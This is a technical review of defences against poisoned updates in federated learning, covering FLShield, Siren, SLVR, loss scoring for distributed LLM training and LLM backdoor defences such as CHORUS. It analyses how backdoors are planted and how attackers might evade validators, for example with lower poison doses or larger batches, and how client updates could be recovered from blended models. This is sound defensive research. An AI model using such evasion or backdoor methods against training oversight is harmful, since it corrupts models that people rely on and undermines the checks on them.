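Separating the classes also helps honest validators agree with each other. An overall loss impact is an average over whatever examples a validator has. For a validator whose share of class *k* is π_{v,k}, it equals

$$\sum_k \pi_{v,k}\,\text{LIPC}_k(E,v)$$

The poisoned model from the table above has a loss impact of −0.40 on coats and +0.12 on every other class. A validator whose data is half coats would report 0.5 × (−0.40) + 0.5 × 0.12, or −0.14 overall. A validator whose data is half boots and about 5.6% coats would report about +0.09. The two validators would disagree about whether the model is harmful or helpful, even though both are honest. If they report by class, both would report −0.40 for coats, apart from sampling error.

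To test this, Kabir and colleagues divided Fashion-MNIST among 100 validators, using the ten-group split described earlier. They measured the distance between validators' full reports, which cover every class and every model. The mean distance was almost the same for validators in the same group (0.0126) as for validators in different groups (0.0128). When they reduced each model's result to one overall loss impact, the reports from some groups visibly formed separate clusters.

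The server tries to detect false reports by looking for unusual ones, so honest reports should not depend on each validator's mix of classes. If they did, the server would either discard honest validators with rare data or have to tolerate large deviations, which would make false reports harder to detect.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, its groups differ only in how much of each class they hold. Each group's coats are a random sample from the same pool, so reports by class should agree. If clients in one country have mostly winter coats and clients in another have raincoats, a model could improve on one kind and get worse on the other, and the reports would differ even within a class. Second, the distances come only from the Fashion-MNIST experiment, although FLShield also performed well on loan records split by US state, where differences within a class are likely.

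The other weakness is missing values. Each client had 600 images and held back 30% of them, or 180. About half of these came from its group's class, which leaves an average of ten for each of the other nine classes. In Kabir and colleagues' algorithm, a validator leaves a class blank unless it has more than ten examples of that class, so many entries were probably blank. The server fills the blanks with estimates based on the other reports. If Kabir and colleagues calculated the distances after this step, some of the agreement comes from the estimates.

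Rahman and colleagues provide independent evidence for working class by class. They show that an honest client's expected accuracy is an average of the model's accuracy on each class, weighted by the client's share of each class, like the average above. A client with many examples of hard classes will therefore report low accuracy even if it is honest. Their server pools the counts from all clients to estimate accuracy on each class, calculates what each client should report given its mix of labels, and uses the difference between that and what the client does report.

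The experiment used CIFAR-10 with very uneven data and 20 honest clients. When the server used raw accuracy reports, it excluded 18.3 of the 20 clients on average, and the model's accuracy fell to 16.3%. With the adjustment for classes, it excluded none. The full defence also limits how many clients the server may exclude and checks the direction of each update, but these features explain little of the difference. With raw reports and only the limit, the server still excluded 8 honest clients. With the adjustment but no direction check, it excluded only 2% of honest clients.

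Their results also show that checking each class separately can make detection harder. When data is very uneven, a few attackers may hold most of the examples of a class, and their reports then determine what the server treats as normal for it. If they also falsify their reports, the server finds only 1 attacker in 24. FLShield's validators face a similar risk with any class that few honest clients hold.

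### Backdoors and the size of the dose

Kabir and colleagues argue that LIPC can detect a backdoor even though clean examples lack the trigger, because a malicious client trains on fewer clean examples. A client trains on batches of 64 examples. If 20 of them carry the trigger and a false label, only 44 teach the model its normal task, while an honest client uses all 64. The malicious client's model then improves less on clean data. Its LIPC may well be positive, but it ranks below that of honest models, which is enough for the server to drop it.

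An attacker can evade detection by using fewer poisoned examples. Kabir and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples per batch for a distributed backdoor, in which each malicious client trains on one of four parts of a trigger pattern. As expected, more poisoned examples led to lower LIPC scores relative to the median. With very few poisoned examples, the malicious models ranked in the top half, and FLShield accepted them.

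But in this experiment, the doses that passed the test were too weak to plant the backdoor. The attack failed with fewer than 8 poisoned examples per batch (12.5%), even under plain averaging. With 4 per batch, the final model gave the attacker's answer on only 3.31% of triggered inputs. This is close to the 2.75% on CIFAR-10 and 3.03% on Fashion-MNIST that Kabir and colleagues measured when they removed every malicious update.

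This is a good result for one trigger type, but there is no obvious reason the two thresholds should always fall in this order. The dose needed to plant a backdoor depends on how easily the model learns the trigger, how many clients take part in the attack and how long they continue it. The dose FLShield detects depends on how much honest models differ from one another. If the trigger is easy to learn and honest models vary widely, a range of doses could plant the backdoor without being detected.

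The argument also assumes that a malicious client keeps to the normal batch size, which it doesn't have to do. It could train on 64 clean examples and 8 poisoned ones in a batch of 72, or do extra training on clean data to compensate. Learning the trigger might still interfere with the normal task, but poisoned examples would no longer displace clean ones. The dose experiment doesn't cover this case.

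Kabir and colleagues also tested two backdoors on CIFAR-10 that use unusual but real images instead of an added pattern. One makes the model label Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks, and the other makes it label green cars as birds. The table gives the final backdoor accuracy, with a range where FLShield's two versions differ.

| Defence | Southwest aeroplanes | Green cars |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85.71% | 100% |
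| Every malicious update removed | 8.67% | 0% |
| FLShield | 7.65–9.18% | 0% |

FLShield matched perfect removal, so its success isn't limited to pattern triggers. But Kabir and colleagues report only the final backdoor accuracy for these attacks and did not vary the dose, so it is unknown whether a weaker version could pass the test and still work. With these backdoors, the average loss for a class can also hide damage to part of that class. If 2% of cars are green, a model can get all of them wrong with little effect on the mean loss for cars.

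### Rare classes and tasks without classes

LIPC needs labelled classes and enough examples of each. With 100 equally common classes, a validator would need at least 1,100 held-back examples to have more than ten of every class. A validator that holds back 30% of its data would therefore need about 3,700 examples in total, while each client in FLShield's image experiments had 500 or 600.

Filling in missing values helps when other validators have the class. Kabir and colleagues deleted validation results at random and found that most ways of filling the gaps worked well, even a simple mean. A rare class is harder because most or all validators will lack it at the same time. If none of them has enough examples, the missing values can't be estimated, and an attacker could damage that class without affecting the score.

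Kabir and colleagues also restrict FLShield to classification, and say that extending it to text generation or recommendation seems challenging. Treating a language model as a classifier that chooses the next token (a word or part of a word) would create an enormous number of classes. Covenant-72B, a recent 72-billion-parameter model, has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens, and most of them would be too rare to score. Tokens also wouldn't match the harm that matters, because a model that refuses certain requests can do so in ordinary words.

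What people have carried over to language models is the before-and-after comparison, without the classes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system for training runs that anyone on the internet can join. A validator scores a contribution Δ by

$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

where θ is the current model, *D* is a random sample of the training text and β is a small step size. The sign is the same as in LIPC, but there is only one number for each contribution. The scores varied so much from round to round that Lidin and colleagues use them only to rank the contributors they test in a given round. They tested five per round and kept a running rating for each, based on its ranks. The 15 contributors with the highest overall scores then shaped the model. In this way they trained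 a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds.

Gauntlet requires each contributor to train on text assigned to it, and the validator checks whether the contributor's update lowers the loss more on that text than on random text. This check catches contributors who copy someone else's update, but it isn't designed to find harm to a particular ability.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used the same score to select contributors for the much larger model of that name. They trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres. Loss scoring is therefore practical even for large language models, but neither run yields a TPR or TNR for detecting attackers, because nobody knew which contributors, if any, were malicious. The simulations for the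 smaller model tested a contributor with extra data and one whose model was three steps out of date, but not poisoning. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may go undetected. The validator can also draw test text from the common training set, which a server in ordinary federated learning can't do.

A single loss on ordinary text has the weakness LIPC was meant to fix. An update could make a language model worse at one language or subject and better at others. One remedy would be to take a minimum over languages or topics, much as FedVal adds terms for demographic groups. But someone would have to choose the groups in advance, and an attacker could target something none of them covers. Valadi and colleagues leave open how well FedVal would resist attacks in regression, where a model predicts a number.

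*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) defends language models by classifying the clients' updates directly. Each client trains small add-on matrices, known as LoRA adapters, while the main model stays fixed, and a classifier estimates how likely each adapter update is to be malicious. This method doesn't need classes or a validation loss, but someone must first train the classifier on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, and an unfamiliar attack may not resemble them.

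*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) presents CHORUS, a defence that works without a server. Each participant checks the adapters it receives from its neighbours and rejects those that appear to contain a backdoor. The attack makes a model refuse any request that contains a secret trigger. CHORUS reduced the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, within 0.6 percentage points of a defence that knows who the attackers are. It needs no shared validation data and no knowledge of the trigger.

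## FLShield: clients as validators

In FLShield, clients test each other's updates because they have the varied, labelled examples that the server lacks. An update can reveal the data behind it to the clients testing it, so FLShield blends updates before anyone tests them. Some of these clients may also be attackers who submit false reports, so FLShield compares the reports and discards those that don't fit with the others. Kabir and colleagues released FLShield as a preprint in 2023 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024.

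A round has nine steps:

1. Each participating client trains the global model on 70% of its data and sends its update to the server. It keeps the other 30% for validation.
2. The server blends the updates into representative models.
3. The server picks validators at random from the clients and sends them the representative models and the previous global model. Each validator computes the loss impact per class (LIPC) of every model it receives, using at most 30 examples per class. It leaves a class blank if it has too few examples.
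4. The server fills in the blanks with estimates.
5. The server discards reports that differ too much from the rest.
6. For each representative model, the server averages the remaining reports class by class. It ranks the models by their lowest class average.
7. The server accepts the top half of the models and retrieves the individual updates that belong to them.
8. The server scales down any of these updates that are unusually large.
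9. The server averages the individual updates, giving each the same weight, and adds the result to the global model.

### Blending the updates

FLShield has two kinds of representative model. In the version that Kabir and colleagues call *bijective*, the server builds one for each client. It starts with the client's own update and adds a share of every other update that points in a similar direction. Client *i*'s representative model is

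$$E_i = G + (1-\tau)\,g_i + \tau\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq i} s_{ij}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\neq i} s_{ij}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \max\left(0, \cos(g_i, g_j)\right)$$

where *G* is the global model, g_i is client *i*'s update and τ is the share that comes from other clients. The default is τ = 0.75, so a client's own update makes up only a quarter of its representative model. An update at a right angle or more to g_i gets no weight.

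Suppose a round has 15 honest clients and 10 malicious ones, and two updates have a cosine similarity of 0.6 if they come from the same group and 0.2 otherwise. Malicious clients then contribute 14% of the content of an honest client's representative model and 73% of a malicious client's, so the two groups of models remain distinct after blending.

Blending also makes the groups easier to tell apart. In this example, it shrinks the difference between two honest models to about 21% of its original size, but the average difference between honest and malicious models only to 59%. If losses change roughly in proportion, the gap between the groups becomes almost three times as large relative to the variation among honest clients. This may partly explain why the defence failed without blending (τ = 0) but caught every malicious update with τ = 0.75. Kabir and colleagues attribute the failure to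 poor generalisation, which fits this account because blending averages away much of what is specific to one client's few hundred examples.

The benefit depends on honest updates being more similar to each other than to malicious ones. If all 25 updates were equally similar, both differences would shrink to 22%, and blending would not help. FLShield therefore still relies partly on comparing updates, which works poorly on non-IID data. In the example, an honest client whose update resembles honest and malicious ones equally would get a representative model with 31% malicious content. This is more than twice the usual share for an honest client, so the model could rank low.

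Kabir and colleagues checked the assumption on Fashion-MNIST under label flipping. On average, honest updates were closer to each other than to malicious ones, with IID data and with two kinds of non-IID data. In one round of training on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 100 representative models, scores fell as the malicious share of a model rose, and every mostly malicious model ranked in the bottom half. These checks cover only label flipping, and a backdoor leaves a smaller gap between honest and malicious scores.

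In the other version, the server sorts the updates into clusters with K-means, which works like 2-means but allows more than two clusters. It then averages the updates in each cluster to form a representative model. The server tries every number of clusters from two up to half the number of clients and keeps the one with the best *silhouette score*, which is high when updates are close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. All the clients in a cluster pass or fail together, so the method works best when each cluster is purely honest or purely malicious. Kabir and colleagues compared K-means with three other algorithms and found that K-means came closest to this separation overall.

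With 25 clients, the cluster version produces at most 12 models to test, while the bijective version always produces 25. Clustering therefore suits large systems better, because one model per client would require too much downloading and testing. With only a few banks or hospitals, one model per client is practical, and clusters would be so small that putting a single client in the wrong one could spoil a large part of the round.

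### From reports to a new global model

A validator's report is a table with one row for each representative model and one column for each class. With 25 models and ten classes, the table has 250 entries, and a validator with no pictures of boots leaves 25 of them blank. The next step compares whole reports, so the server fills in the blanks by *iterative imputation*, which starts with rough guesses and repeatedly predicts each missing number from the others.

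The default method for that comparison is the *elliptic envelope*, which fits an ellipse (in many dimensions) around the bulk of the reports and rejects those outside it. Kabir and colleagues also tried two other standard outlier detectors. With all three, the server excluded 100% of malicious updates and accepted 86.67% of honest ones, whether or not client data was IID. The choice of detector seems to matter little, but FLShield needs one, because lying validators defeated it when the server skipped this step.

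The server estimates missing values before it removes suspicious reports, so a false report can affect the estimates in other validators' tables. Those estimates stay in the average even if the server then discards the false report. The effect should be small when many honest validators have examples of a class, but it could be larger for a rare class. A simple fix would be to estimate the missing values again after removing the suspicious reports.

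FLShield doesn't need many validators. In a test against a backdoor on CIFAR-10, the TPR was 100% with 15, 20 or 25 validators, and 97.5% with 10.

Accepting the top half of the models requires no estimate of the number of attackers, unlike the cut-offs in LFR and Zeno. But it assumes that malicious clients are a minority in every round, and random selection can break this assumption just as it can make a fixed cut-off wrong. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 25 at random for each round, about one round in eight will contain 13 or more malicious clients. The server accepts 13 models in the bijective version, so in such a round at least one must belong to a malicious client even if the ranking is perfect. Malicious clients may also be the majority of validators in that round.

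The experiments probably didn't include rounds like this, since the detection rates are consistent with exactly 10 malicious clients out of 25 in every round. An operator who selects clients at random would probably get somewhat worse results with the same overall share of attackers.

The server then clips the accepted updates, much as an earlier defence called FLAME does. FLAME takes the median length of the updates in a round and shortens any longer update to that length. Clipping comes after the ranking, so it only limits the damage from attackers that the validators missed.

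Finally, the server discards the representative models and averages the clients' own updates, even though the validators approved the representative models and never saw the updates. Kabir and colleagues also tested averaging the accepted representative models, using a distributed backdoor attack on CIFAR-10. Only 8.6% of the content in those models came from malicious clients, but the final backdoor accuracy was 51%, compared with 0.43% when the server averaged individual updates. Detection was almost equally good in both cases, with TPRs of 99% and 100%.

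A backdoor can therefore survive a large reduction in the attackers' share. In the main comparison, plain averaging, where about 40% of the content was malicious, gave a backdoor accuracy of 66.27%, which is not much higher than 51%. Attackers contribute repeatedly, so even a small share per round can be enough. This is a reason for caution about any defence that only dilutes malicious updates. It also means that FLShield's protection depends on whether testing a blend reliably reveals if the update at its core is malicious.

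### Results against three kinds of attack

Kabir and colleagues used four datasets, with 40% of clients malicious unless they state otherwise. Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and E-MNIST each had 100 clients. E-MNIST is a set of handwritten characters, from which they used the ten digits. The fourth dataset, the loan records split by US state, had 51 clients and nine classes of loan status. The image results in the two tables below appear to be for IID data, since the paper reports the non-IID results separately.

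The comparison includes FLTrust, FLAME, *Robust Federated Aggregation* (RFA) and *Adaptive Federated Averaging* (AFA). FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise to the result. RFA uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. AFA drops updates whose direction differs too much from the average. Kabir and colleagues wrote their own versions of FLTrust, FLAME and AFA, so small differences in the results may come from the implementation.

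The next table shows the results under targeted label flipping. Each cell gives source-class recall followed by the attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Defence | Coat to shirt (Fashion-MNIST) | Digit 5 to 3 (E-MNIST) | Automobile to truck (CIFAR-10) | Current to charged off (loans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every malicious update removed | 82.0 / 6.4 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 83.6 / 4.5 | 95.9 / 4.0 |
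| Plain averaging | 36.9 / 36.0 | 64.4 / 34.5 | 50.7 / 42.1 | 47.6 / 52.1 |
| RFA | 26.9 / 44.7 | 77.8 / 20.9 | 52.8 / 7.8 | 32.9 / 65.7 |
| AFA | 36.9 / 36.0 | 58.1 / 40.8 | 48.6 / 44.8 | 37.8 / 60.0 |
| FLAME | 42.0 / 41.4 | 78.2 / 20.7 | 48.9 / 45.4 | 82.2 / 6.2 |
| FLTrust | 59.7 / 21.0 | 98.7 / 0.7 | 57.2 / 35.3 | 89.1 / 7.2 |
| FLShield, clusters | 84.0 / 5.4 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 81.1 / 5.3 | 97.4 / 2.6 |
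| FLShield, bijective | 81.0 / 6.4 | 99.1 / 0.3 | 83.6 / 6.1 | 97.7 / 2.2 |

Both versions of FLShield achieve recall within 2.5 points of perfect removal on every dataset. FLTrust is almost as good on digits and slightly worse on loans, but it fails to stop much of the attack on clothing and photographs. FLAME is designed to find clusters of malicious updates, but Kabir and colleagues found that its clustering algorithm couldn't separate honest from malicious clients under this attack.

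With RFA on CIFAR-10, the model recognised only 52.8% of automobiles but labelled just 7.8% as trucks. The remaining 39% received some other label, which is odd because the attack only trains the model to mistake automobiles for trucks. Either RFA distorted the model in a different way or one of the numbers is wrong.

FLShield sometimes performs better than a defence that removes every malicious update and no honest ones, for example in the coat and loan experiments. Kabir and colleagues suggest that this is because FLShield also filters out honest updates that generalise badly. That is possible, but most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

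FLShield's advantage is smaller against the other two attacks. The next table shows backdoor accuracy under the distributed backdoor (lower is better) and main accuracy under the untargeted attack with reversed updates.

| Defence | Backdoor, Fashion-MNIST | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Untargeted, Fashion-MNIST | Untargeted, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every malicious update removed | 3.0% | 2.8% | 85.4% | 79.1% |
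| Plain averaging | 56.2% | 66.3% | 31.6% | 15.3% |
| RFA | 91.4% | 6.1% | 87.2% | 80.4% |
| AFA | 53.8% | 68.6% | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| FLAME | 6.2% | 4.7% | 86.6% | 79.6% |
| FLTrust | 6.5% | 20.2% | 86.0% | 80.1% |
| FLShield, clusters | 3.3% | 1.7% | 85.3% | 80.8% |
| FLShield, bijective | 5.1% | 1.7% | 85.1% | 80.8% |

Against the untargeted attack, RFA, FLAME and FLTrust all did about as well as FLShield, and slightly better on Fashion-MNIST. A reversed update points in a clearly different direction from honest updates, so comparing updates is enough to detect it. FLAME also stopped most of the backdoor on both datasets. FLShield was the only method in the comparison that worked well against all three attacks, and its largest advantage was against label flipping. These results support a narrower claim than Kabir and colleagues' conclusion that validation is the only reliable defence against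 poisoning.

FLShield's weakest result was on the loan data. Under the distributed backdoor, the cluster version stayed close to perfect removal, but the bijective version did noticeably worse. Clients in different states have different borrowers, and these differences may hide the small drop in score that a backdoor causes.

Kabir and colleagues also tested label flipping on non-IID Fashion-MNIST data. They used the ten-group split and one that draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate uneven shares. FLShield performed about as well as perfect removal on both. Its performance on Fashion-MNIST also did not drop noticeably with any share of malicious clients from 10% to 45%.

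Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *FedSurrogate*, where their review of earlier backdoor defences describes FLShield as sensitive to differences between honest clients, whose updates can look inconsistent with the behaviour validators expect. The review also lists FLShield among recent defences that often exclude honest clients. FLShield's good results on uneven Fashion-MNIST data are evidence that such exclusions need not harm the final model. But that test used label flipping, and FLShield's one weak result was for a backdoor on naturally non-IID data, the situation that concerns Abacha and colleagues.

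### What validators could learn about other clients

Representative models are also meant to protect privacy. In a *gradient inversion* attack, someone who sees an update tries to reconstruct the training images behind it by starting with random pixels and adjusting them until they would produce a matching update. If validators received local updates directly, a malicious validator could attempt this on any client's data.

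Kabir and colleagues ran a well-known version of the attack on CIFAR-10 images, using 5,000 search steps and batches of 16, a small size that makes the attack easier. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, the attacker also knew the images' labels and some internal statistics of the network. They measured success with LPIPS, a score of how different two images look. A lower score means that more private information has leaked.

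The average score was 0.46–0.48 when the attacker saw a single client's update and 0.61 when it saw a cluster's representative model. The difference was greater for the best reconstruction, which scored 0.09–0.13 from a single client and 0.48–0.53 from a cluster. A few images therefore leaked almost completely from individual updates, but none came close to that from a cluster's representative model. For the bijective version, Kabir and colleagues showed images reconstructed from systems of 25 and 50 clients. These images were unrecognisable even in the setting most favourable to the attacker.

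This test treats each representative model separately, but in the bijective version a validator may receive all of them, and together they could reveal much more. Take 25 updates that are all equally similar. Each representative model then contains 25% of one client's update and about 3% of each of the others. In exact terms, the blended update is

$$e_i = \frac{7g_i + \sum_j g_j}{32}$$

The sum of all 25 blends equals the sum of all 25 original updates, so the validator can calculate

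$$g_i = \frac{32e_i - \sum_j e_j}{7}$$

and recover every client's update exactly. It could then run the inversion attack as if there had been no blending.

Real updates aren't equally similar, so a validator would first have to work out the weights, which depend only on the angles between the updates. The validator can't see these angles, but it can measure the lengths of the 25 blends and the inner products between them, which gives 325 numbers. The lengths and inner products of the original updates are also 325 numbers, so an attacker who knows the blending formula may be able to solve for them, at least approximately. Sending each validator only some of the representative models would make this harder.

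The cluster version doesn't have this weakness, because one average can't be separated into its members without further information. But neither K-means nor the silhouette score prevents a cluster from containing a single client, and in that case the representative model is that client's own model. Clients with unusual data are the most likely to end up alone. A minimum cluster size would solve this problem, but it would also force unlike clients together.

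Neither kind of blending hides anything from the server, which receives every update. Kabir and colleagues suggest an extension with two servers. Each client splits its update into two parts that add up to the original and sends one part to each server. The servers then build the representative models and the new global model using *secure two-party computation*, which lets them calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. This protects the clients only if the servers don't share what they receive with each other.

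### The cost of validation

A client that holds back 30% of its data trains on 420 of its 600 images, or 350 of 500 on CIFAR-10. Kabir and colleagues say that this does no harm, because FLShield's results match those of perfect removal, in which the server removes every malicious update. The comparison supports that conclusion only if clients in the perfect-removal runs trained on all their data. Holding back data would also matter more to clients that have very little.

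Validation also takes a lot of computation in the bijective version. Suppose a validator has 180 held-back images and tests 25 representative models and the old global model. It has to make 4,680 predictions, one for each image with each model. Training once on 420 images takes about as much computation as 1,260 predictions, because each image requires a prediction and then working out how to change the model, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the prediction. Validation therefore takes about as much computation as three or four more passes over the training data.

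The validator must also download 25 extra models, and the next round can't start until the reports arrive. This may be acceptable for hospitals with their own computers, but it would be a heavy burden for phones.

Kabir and colleagues point out that when a system has many clients, validators can work in parallel, each testing only some of the models. This divides the work but makes the reports harder to compare. If two validators test different models, their tables have no measured rows in common, and the server must rely more on estimates when it looks for false reports. Clustering reduces the work without this drawback.

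### SLVR: checks that keep both the update and the data private

*SLVR* (2025) also proposes using clients' data for validation, but it runs the test inside *secure multi-party computation* (MPC), a family of methods that let several parties calculate a result from private inputs and learn nothing except that result. The clients don't receive anyone else's model, not even a blended one. FLShield's two-server extension is a special case of MPC, but its validators still see representative models.

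A simple form of MPC works by splitting numbers into random-looking shares. To hide the number 12, a client might send 47 to one computer and −35 to another. To hide 5, another client might send −20 and 25. Each computer adds the shares it has, which gives 27 and −10, and these totals add up to 17, the correct sum. Neither computer learns the 12 or the 5. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so that a single share gives no information about the hidden number. The computers can also multiply and compare hidden numbers, but they have to exchange messages to do so.

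With these operations, a system can run a neural network on private images. One client contributes its update, another contributes labelled examples, and the system outputs a measure of how well the updated model performs on those examples. *SLVR* describes this as the first framework for such checks on private inputs from different clients. A committee of clients supplies the validation data, and the server keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring updates. The method therefore needs no public validation data. SafeFL tried to avoid the same need by constructing synthetic examples.

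MPC also limits what a dishonest validator can do. In FLShield, a validator calculates its own results, so it can send any numbers it likes. If the MPC protocol guards against cheating, the result is correct for the data the validator supplied. The validator can still supply bad data, such as pictures of coats labelled "shirt", because no protocol can check that a private label is true. But it has to choose that data without seeing the models, which makes it harder to favour a particular one.

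In tests against model poisoning, *SLVR* was competitive with earlier defences under ordinary attacks and did better than them under an adaptive attack designed to be as strong as possible given the attackers' assumed abilities. SLVR's main comparison had 10% malicious clients and another experiment had 20%, while FLShield's tests mostly had 40%, so the results don't establish which is more robust. They do suggest that private client data can replace a public validation set when attackers are a fairly small minority.

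The small share of attackers may also help explain why *SLVR* can check individual updates, whereas FLShield failed without blending. If one client in ten is malicious, the server can rank some honest updates wrongly and still keep mostly honest ones. If 40% were malicious, the same amount of noise in the scores would let in many more attackers. MPC makes blending unnecessary for privacy, but the system could still blend updates inside the computation if that made the scores more reliable.

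The validation data can also stay up to date. A fixed test set at the server slowly becomes less representative if the clients' data changes over time, for example when a clothing retailer brings out a new season's coats. *SLVR* can replace its validation data with newer examples from clients without revealing them. FLShield's validators could do something similar by setting aside recent data for validation.

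The main drawback is the extra work that secure computation requires. A neural network performs a great many multiplications and comparisons for every image, and each takes far more work under MPC than on an ordinary computer. *SLVR* works with existing MPC protocols, so an operator can choose between less demanding ones, which assume that the computers follow the protocol, and more demanding ones, which also protect against computers that deviate from it.

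## Siren: clients that raise alarms

Siren requires much less of its clients than FLShield or *SLVR*. Each client tests only two models, the new global model and the one it trained in the previous round, and reports the result in a single bit. Guo and colleagues presented Siren at the ACM Symposium on Cloud Computing in November 2021. In 2024 they published an extended version, Siren+, which also adds noise to protect the clients' data.

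### The client's test

Each client sets aside a small part of its data as a private test set and keeps a copy of its latest local model. When a new global model arrives, the client takes four steps:

1. It measures the accuracy of the global model and of its own model on the test set.
2. If the global model does well enough in comparison, the client stays silent and trains the global model further, as in ordinary federated learning.
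3. Otherwise it sends an alarm and goes on training its own model instead.
4. Either way, it sends the server the difference between the model it ends with and the global model it received.

Because of step 3, a poisoned global model doesn't overwrite what an honest client has already learned. The client loses only the other clients' latest contributions. It sends its alarm through an encrypted channel so that nobody can change it on the way.

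Let ω_t be the global model's accuracy on client *i*'s test set, and ω_t^(i) the accuracy of the client's own model. The client stays silent if

$$\omega_t - \omega_t^{(i)} \ge C_c$$

where the threshold C_c is 4 percentage points. This is a surprising rule. To detect damage, one would expect a client to raise an alarm when the global model is clearly worse than its own. Under the published rule, the global model has to be at least four points better, and a client raises an alarm even if the two models are equally good. A misprint seems unlikely, because the pseudocode and the explanation agree, and the explanation calls the threshold positive.

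The rule may work early in training, when a model that combines ten clients' work can be far ahead of any single client's model. Near convergence, it should produce constant false alarms. Without an attack, the global model reached 91.46% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, so every client whose own model scored above about 87.5% would raise an alarm. A client whose own model scores above 96% would always raise one, because no global model can beat it by four points. Non-IID data makes false alarms even more likely, since a model that a client has just trained on mostly coats will do well on a test set of mostly coats. Clients that raise alarms keep training their own models, so constant alarms would stop them from building on a shared model.

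A later system, *CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025), uses the rule one would expect, in which a client raises an alarm only if the global model scores worse than the client's own by some margin. The global model's score ω_t must be below ω_t^(i) × (1 − C_c), where ω_t^(i) is the score of the client's own model and C_c is the threshold. If the client's own model scores 89% and the threshold is 4% in both systems, a CoSIFL client raises an alarm when the global model scores below 85.4%, and a Siren client does so when the global model scores below 93%.

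The CoSIFL rule avoids most false alarms but can let poisoned updates through, because the server inspects updates only after an alarm. Suppose attackers send poisoned updates in every round and never raise alarms. In the first round nobody raises an alarm, so the server accepts every update and the global model becomes poisoned. In the second round the honest clients raise alarms, and the server removes the malicious updates. In the third round the global model is sound again, so the honest clients raise no alarms and the server accepts every update. The attack would succeed in every other round until the server banned the attackers.

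Guo and colleagues don't see this pattern in their results. They report that poisoned updates can get through without any client raising an alarm only in the first round of an attack, and that the complete system's accuracy does not suddenly drop. This suggests that the server was inspecting updates in almost every round. The published rule would cause this, but so could alarms from malicious clients. Siren may therefore work partly because its clients raise so many false alarms, in which case an alarm is weak evidence of an attack.

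Guo and colleagues also tried different values of C_c and found that larger ones greatly reduced the final accuracy. This result fits either rule, because a larger threshold causes more false alarms under the published rule and more missed attacks under the CoSIFL rule.

### How the server responds

The server holds a root test set of 100 clean examples. When it receives an alarm, it doesn't test the global model that the client complained about. It tests the clients. For each one, it adds the client's update to the global model to recover the client's own model, and measures that model's accuracy on the root test set. What happens next depends on who raised an alarm and how well they score:

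- **No alarms.** The server accepts all the updates without testing them.
- **Alarms from clients with similar accuracies.** All the alarming clients score less than 10 points below the best of them. They could all be honest clients that noticed an attack, or all attackers raising false alarms, so the server tests the silent clients too. If the best silent client is more than 10 points below the best alarming one, the server believes the alarms. It excludes every silent client and goes back to the previous global model. Otherwise it treats the alarms as false, excludes every alarming client, keeps the current global model and accepts the silent clients that score less than 10 points below the best silent one.
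- **Alarms from clients with divergent accuracies.** At least one alarming client scores 10 points or more below the best. The server concludes that honest and malicious clients have both raised alarms. It accepts the alarming clients that are close to the best, excludes the rest along with all the silent clients, and goes back to the previous global model.

The server also measures the angle between each update and the update from the client with the best accuracy. If the angle is more than 90°, the server treats the update as malicious, however accurate the model is. FLTrust uses the same cut-off but compares updates with the server's own update.

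In a made-up round with ten clients, four are malicious, and they damaged the global model in the previous round. On Client 1's test set, the global model scores 62% and the client's own model scores 87%, so Client 1 raises an alarm. The other five honest clients and two of the attackers also raise alarms.

| Client | Alarm | Accuracy on the root test set | Angle to client 3's update | Decision |
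|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | Yes | 88% | 35° | Accept |
| 2 (honest) | Yes | 86% | 40° | Accept |
| 3 (honest) | Yes | 89% | 0° | Accept |
| 4 (honest) | Yes | 85% | 45° | Accept |
| 5 (honest) | Yes | 87% | 35° | Accept |
| 6 (honest, unusual data) | Yes | 78% | 60° | Exclude |
| 7 (malicious) | Yes | 83% | 115° | Exclude |
| 8 (malicious) | Yes | 41% | 130° | Exclude |
| 9 (malicious) | No | Not tested | Not measured | Exclude |
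| 10 (malicious) | No | Not tested | Not measured | Exclude |

The accuracies diverge, so the server looks for clients that raised alarms and have accuracy close to client 3's 89%. It excludes client 8, whose accuracy is far lower, and client 7, whose accuracy is close enough but whose update points in the wrong direction. It also excludes client 6, which is honest but 11 percentage points below the best.

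Suppose that clients 7 and 8 had stayed silent and client 6 had scored 82%. The clients that raised alarms would all have had similar accuracies, so the server would have tested the four silent ones. If the best silent client had scored 83%, only 6 points below client 3, the server would have treated the alarms as false and excluded all six honest clients. If the best silent client had scored 48%, the server would have accepted all six.

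The angle check probably works best after a damaging attack. Honest clients that raised alarms kept training their own models, and they compute their updates relative to the same poisoned global model. Their updates therefore share a large component that points away from the damage, so the angles between them are small. When the global model is undamaged, honest updates lack this shared component, and with non-IID data the angles between them can be much larger.

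### Who the server believes

The number of alarms does not affect these decisions. If nine clients raise alarms and the best of them scores 65% on the root test set, a single silent client that scores 58% is enough for the server to reject all nine. If one client raises an alarm and scores 88%, and the best of nine silent clients scores 70%, the server excludes the nine. An alarm only makes the server inspect the clients, and the server then decides which ones to trust based on their scores on the 100 images in the root test set.

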